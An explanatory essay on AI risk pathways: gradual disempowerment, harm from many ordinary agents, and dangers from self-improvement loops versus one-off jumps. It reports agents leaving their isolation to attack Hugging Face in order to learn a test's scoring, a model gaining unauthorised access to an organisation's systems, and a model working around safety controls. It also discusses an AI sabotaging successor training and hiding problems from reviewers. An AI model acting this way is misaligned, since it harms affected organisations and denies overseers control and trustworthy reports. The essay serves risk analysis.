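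Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings. If bad schools and hospitals eventually cut those earnings by a quarter, the government loses 20% of its revenue. If AI companies become so productive that taxes on people's earnings provide only 8% of revenue, the same fall in earnings loses the government only 2%. The laws and elections may be unchanged, but the government has lost most of its financial reason to keep people healthy and educated.

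Similar pressures affect companies. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers to approve them, so even managers who would rather stay in charge have a reason to hand over decisions. Firms that need few human workers can then lobby for laws that suit them, while workers can no longer win concessions by going on strike. People might also depend on AI for the news and advice they use to judge these changes. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power, and each step could seem sensible to whoever takes it.

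This danger requires AI that is cheaper than people at most kinds of work, but not AI that is more intelligent than they are. It doesn't require a loop or a jump. It fits a slow takeoff best, because institutions take years to reorganise and a very fast takeoff might end in some other disaster before they had changed much. A jump could still speed up the process. Byrnes expects his new design to learn each job for itself, so employers could replace people in many occupations at once.

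The main objection is that people would still have votes and property. They could notice what was happening and change course, and if their AI systems were well aligned, they could ask the systems for warnings and advice. Governments already pay pensions to retired people, and companies pay them dividends, so institutions can serve people who do no work.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But retired people live among workers, officials and judges who enforce retirees' rights and expect to retire one day themselves. Aligned AI might not solve the problem, because an AI that faithfully serves one company will help it compete, even if everyone would be better off with less competition. A country that slowed down on its own might also fall behind its rivals.

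Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Several are authoritarian, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work, though Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, courts and army.

### Harm from many ordinary agents

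Large numbers of AI agents might also cause serious harm while doing routine work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, although they were meant to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

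Hundreds of agents can therefore cooperate in a harmful project without self-improvement, a plan to take over or an order from a person. These agents had separate tasks, but many of them faced the same obstacle, which was enough to make them work together. This weakens one reason to worry less about takeover, namely that AIs with separate goals would fail to cooperate.

Anthropic has had the same problem. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, from "very low" to "low".

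The July attack is much weaker evidence that agents would try to seize power. The agents involved were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also depended on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so the agents were not typical of those that customers use.

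Even so, harmful behaviour can become dangerous at scale without an ambitious motive. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around safety controls to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a company's models produced 100 million responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 such cases a day.

Most of those cases would do little harm if unrelated, since each would affect a single task. The danger grows if agents share what they find, because one agent's way around a control can then spread to hundreds of others. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would also need access to something that many lives depend on, such as a power grid, but those skilled at hacking might gain it without permission. A self-improvement loop or a one-off jump could make the agents more capable, but this kind of failure requires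 neither.

### Dangers that the loop adds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several dangers that come from the self-improvement loop itself. One is that capabilities could outpace safety research, careful discussion within a company, and society's ability to respond. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, capabilities advance as much during a three-month safety review as they once did in two and a half years. AI could speed up safety research too, but legislatures and public debate would have trouble keeping pace.

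A one-off jump can also leave safety research behind. Researchers may have years to prepare, but they spend them studying the old kind of AI, and much of what they learn may not apply to the new design. They also have less help than they would in a self-improvement loop, which produces more capable AIs that could work on safety research along the way. If people find the new design on their own, they have only existing AI to assist them.

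Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. An AI that helps to build its successor might alter the training data or hide problems from human reviewers. Salib's argument suggests that the AI would struggle to pass its own goals on to the successor, but sabotaging people's efforts to align the successor could be much easier. If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each act of sabotage, and an AI tries once in each of ten generations, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65%.

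This danger depends on the loop more than any other on Ord's list. When people create a new design themselves, no earlier AI can corrupt it unless they let one write important parts of the code. The new system could still corrupt later ones if its developers asked it to build them. But if its own design were already near-optimal, it might be so capable that it didn't need to corrupt them.

The loop could also make each new release a bigger step. If capability doubles every year and a company releases a model every three months, each model is about 19% more capable than the last. If capability doubles every month, each release is eight times as capable. People would then have no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. This danger is greatest with a one-off jump, because the intermediate systems may never exist. In a loop they do exist, at least inside the company,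 and outsiders could study them if the company agreed or the law required it.

Finally, Ord expects the loop to widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. This requires the loop to accelerate. If two companies follow the same path three months apart, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the leader's AI is initially about 19% more capable. By the fifth doubling, this relative advantage has grown to about 35% if the loop accelerates (r = 1.2) but has shrunk to about 10% if it fades (r = 0.8).

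A one-off jump can give a company a large lead immediately, but the lead may not last. If it comes from one idea, a rival can close much of the gap by learning that idea, as the makers of Leela Zero did after DeepMind published its method for AlphaGo Zero. A lead that comes from thousands of small improvements is harder to steal or copy. Secrecy would therefore matter more after a jump, and the first company might have a strong motive to use its lead before the idea leaked.

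The restrictions Ord suggests include limits on how much capability may rise in a month. These could apply to a jump as well as a loop, but a developer might exceed them in a single training run before anyone had tested the result.
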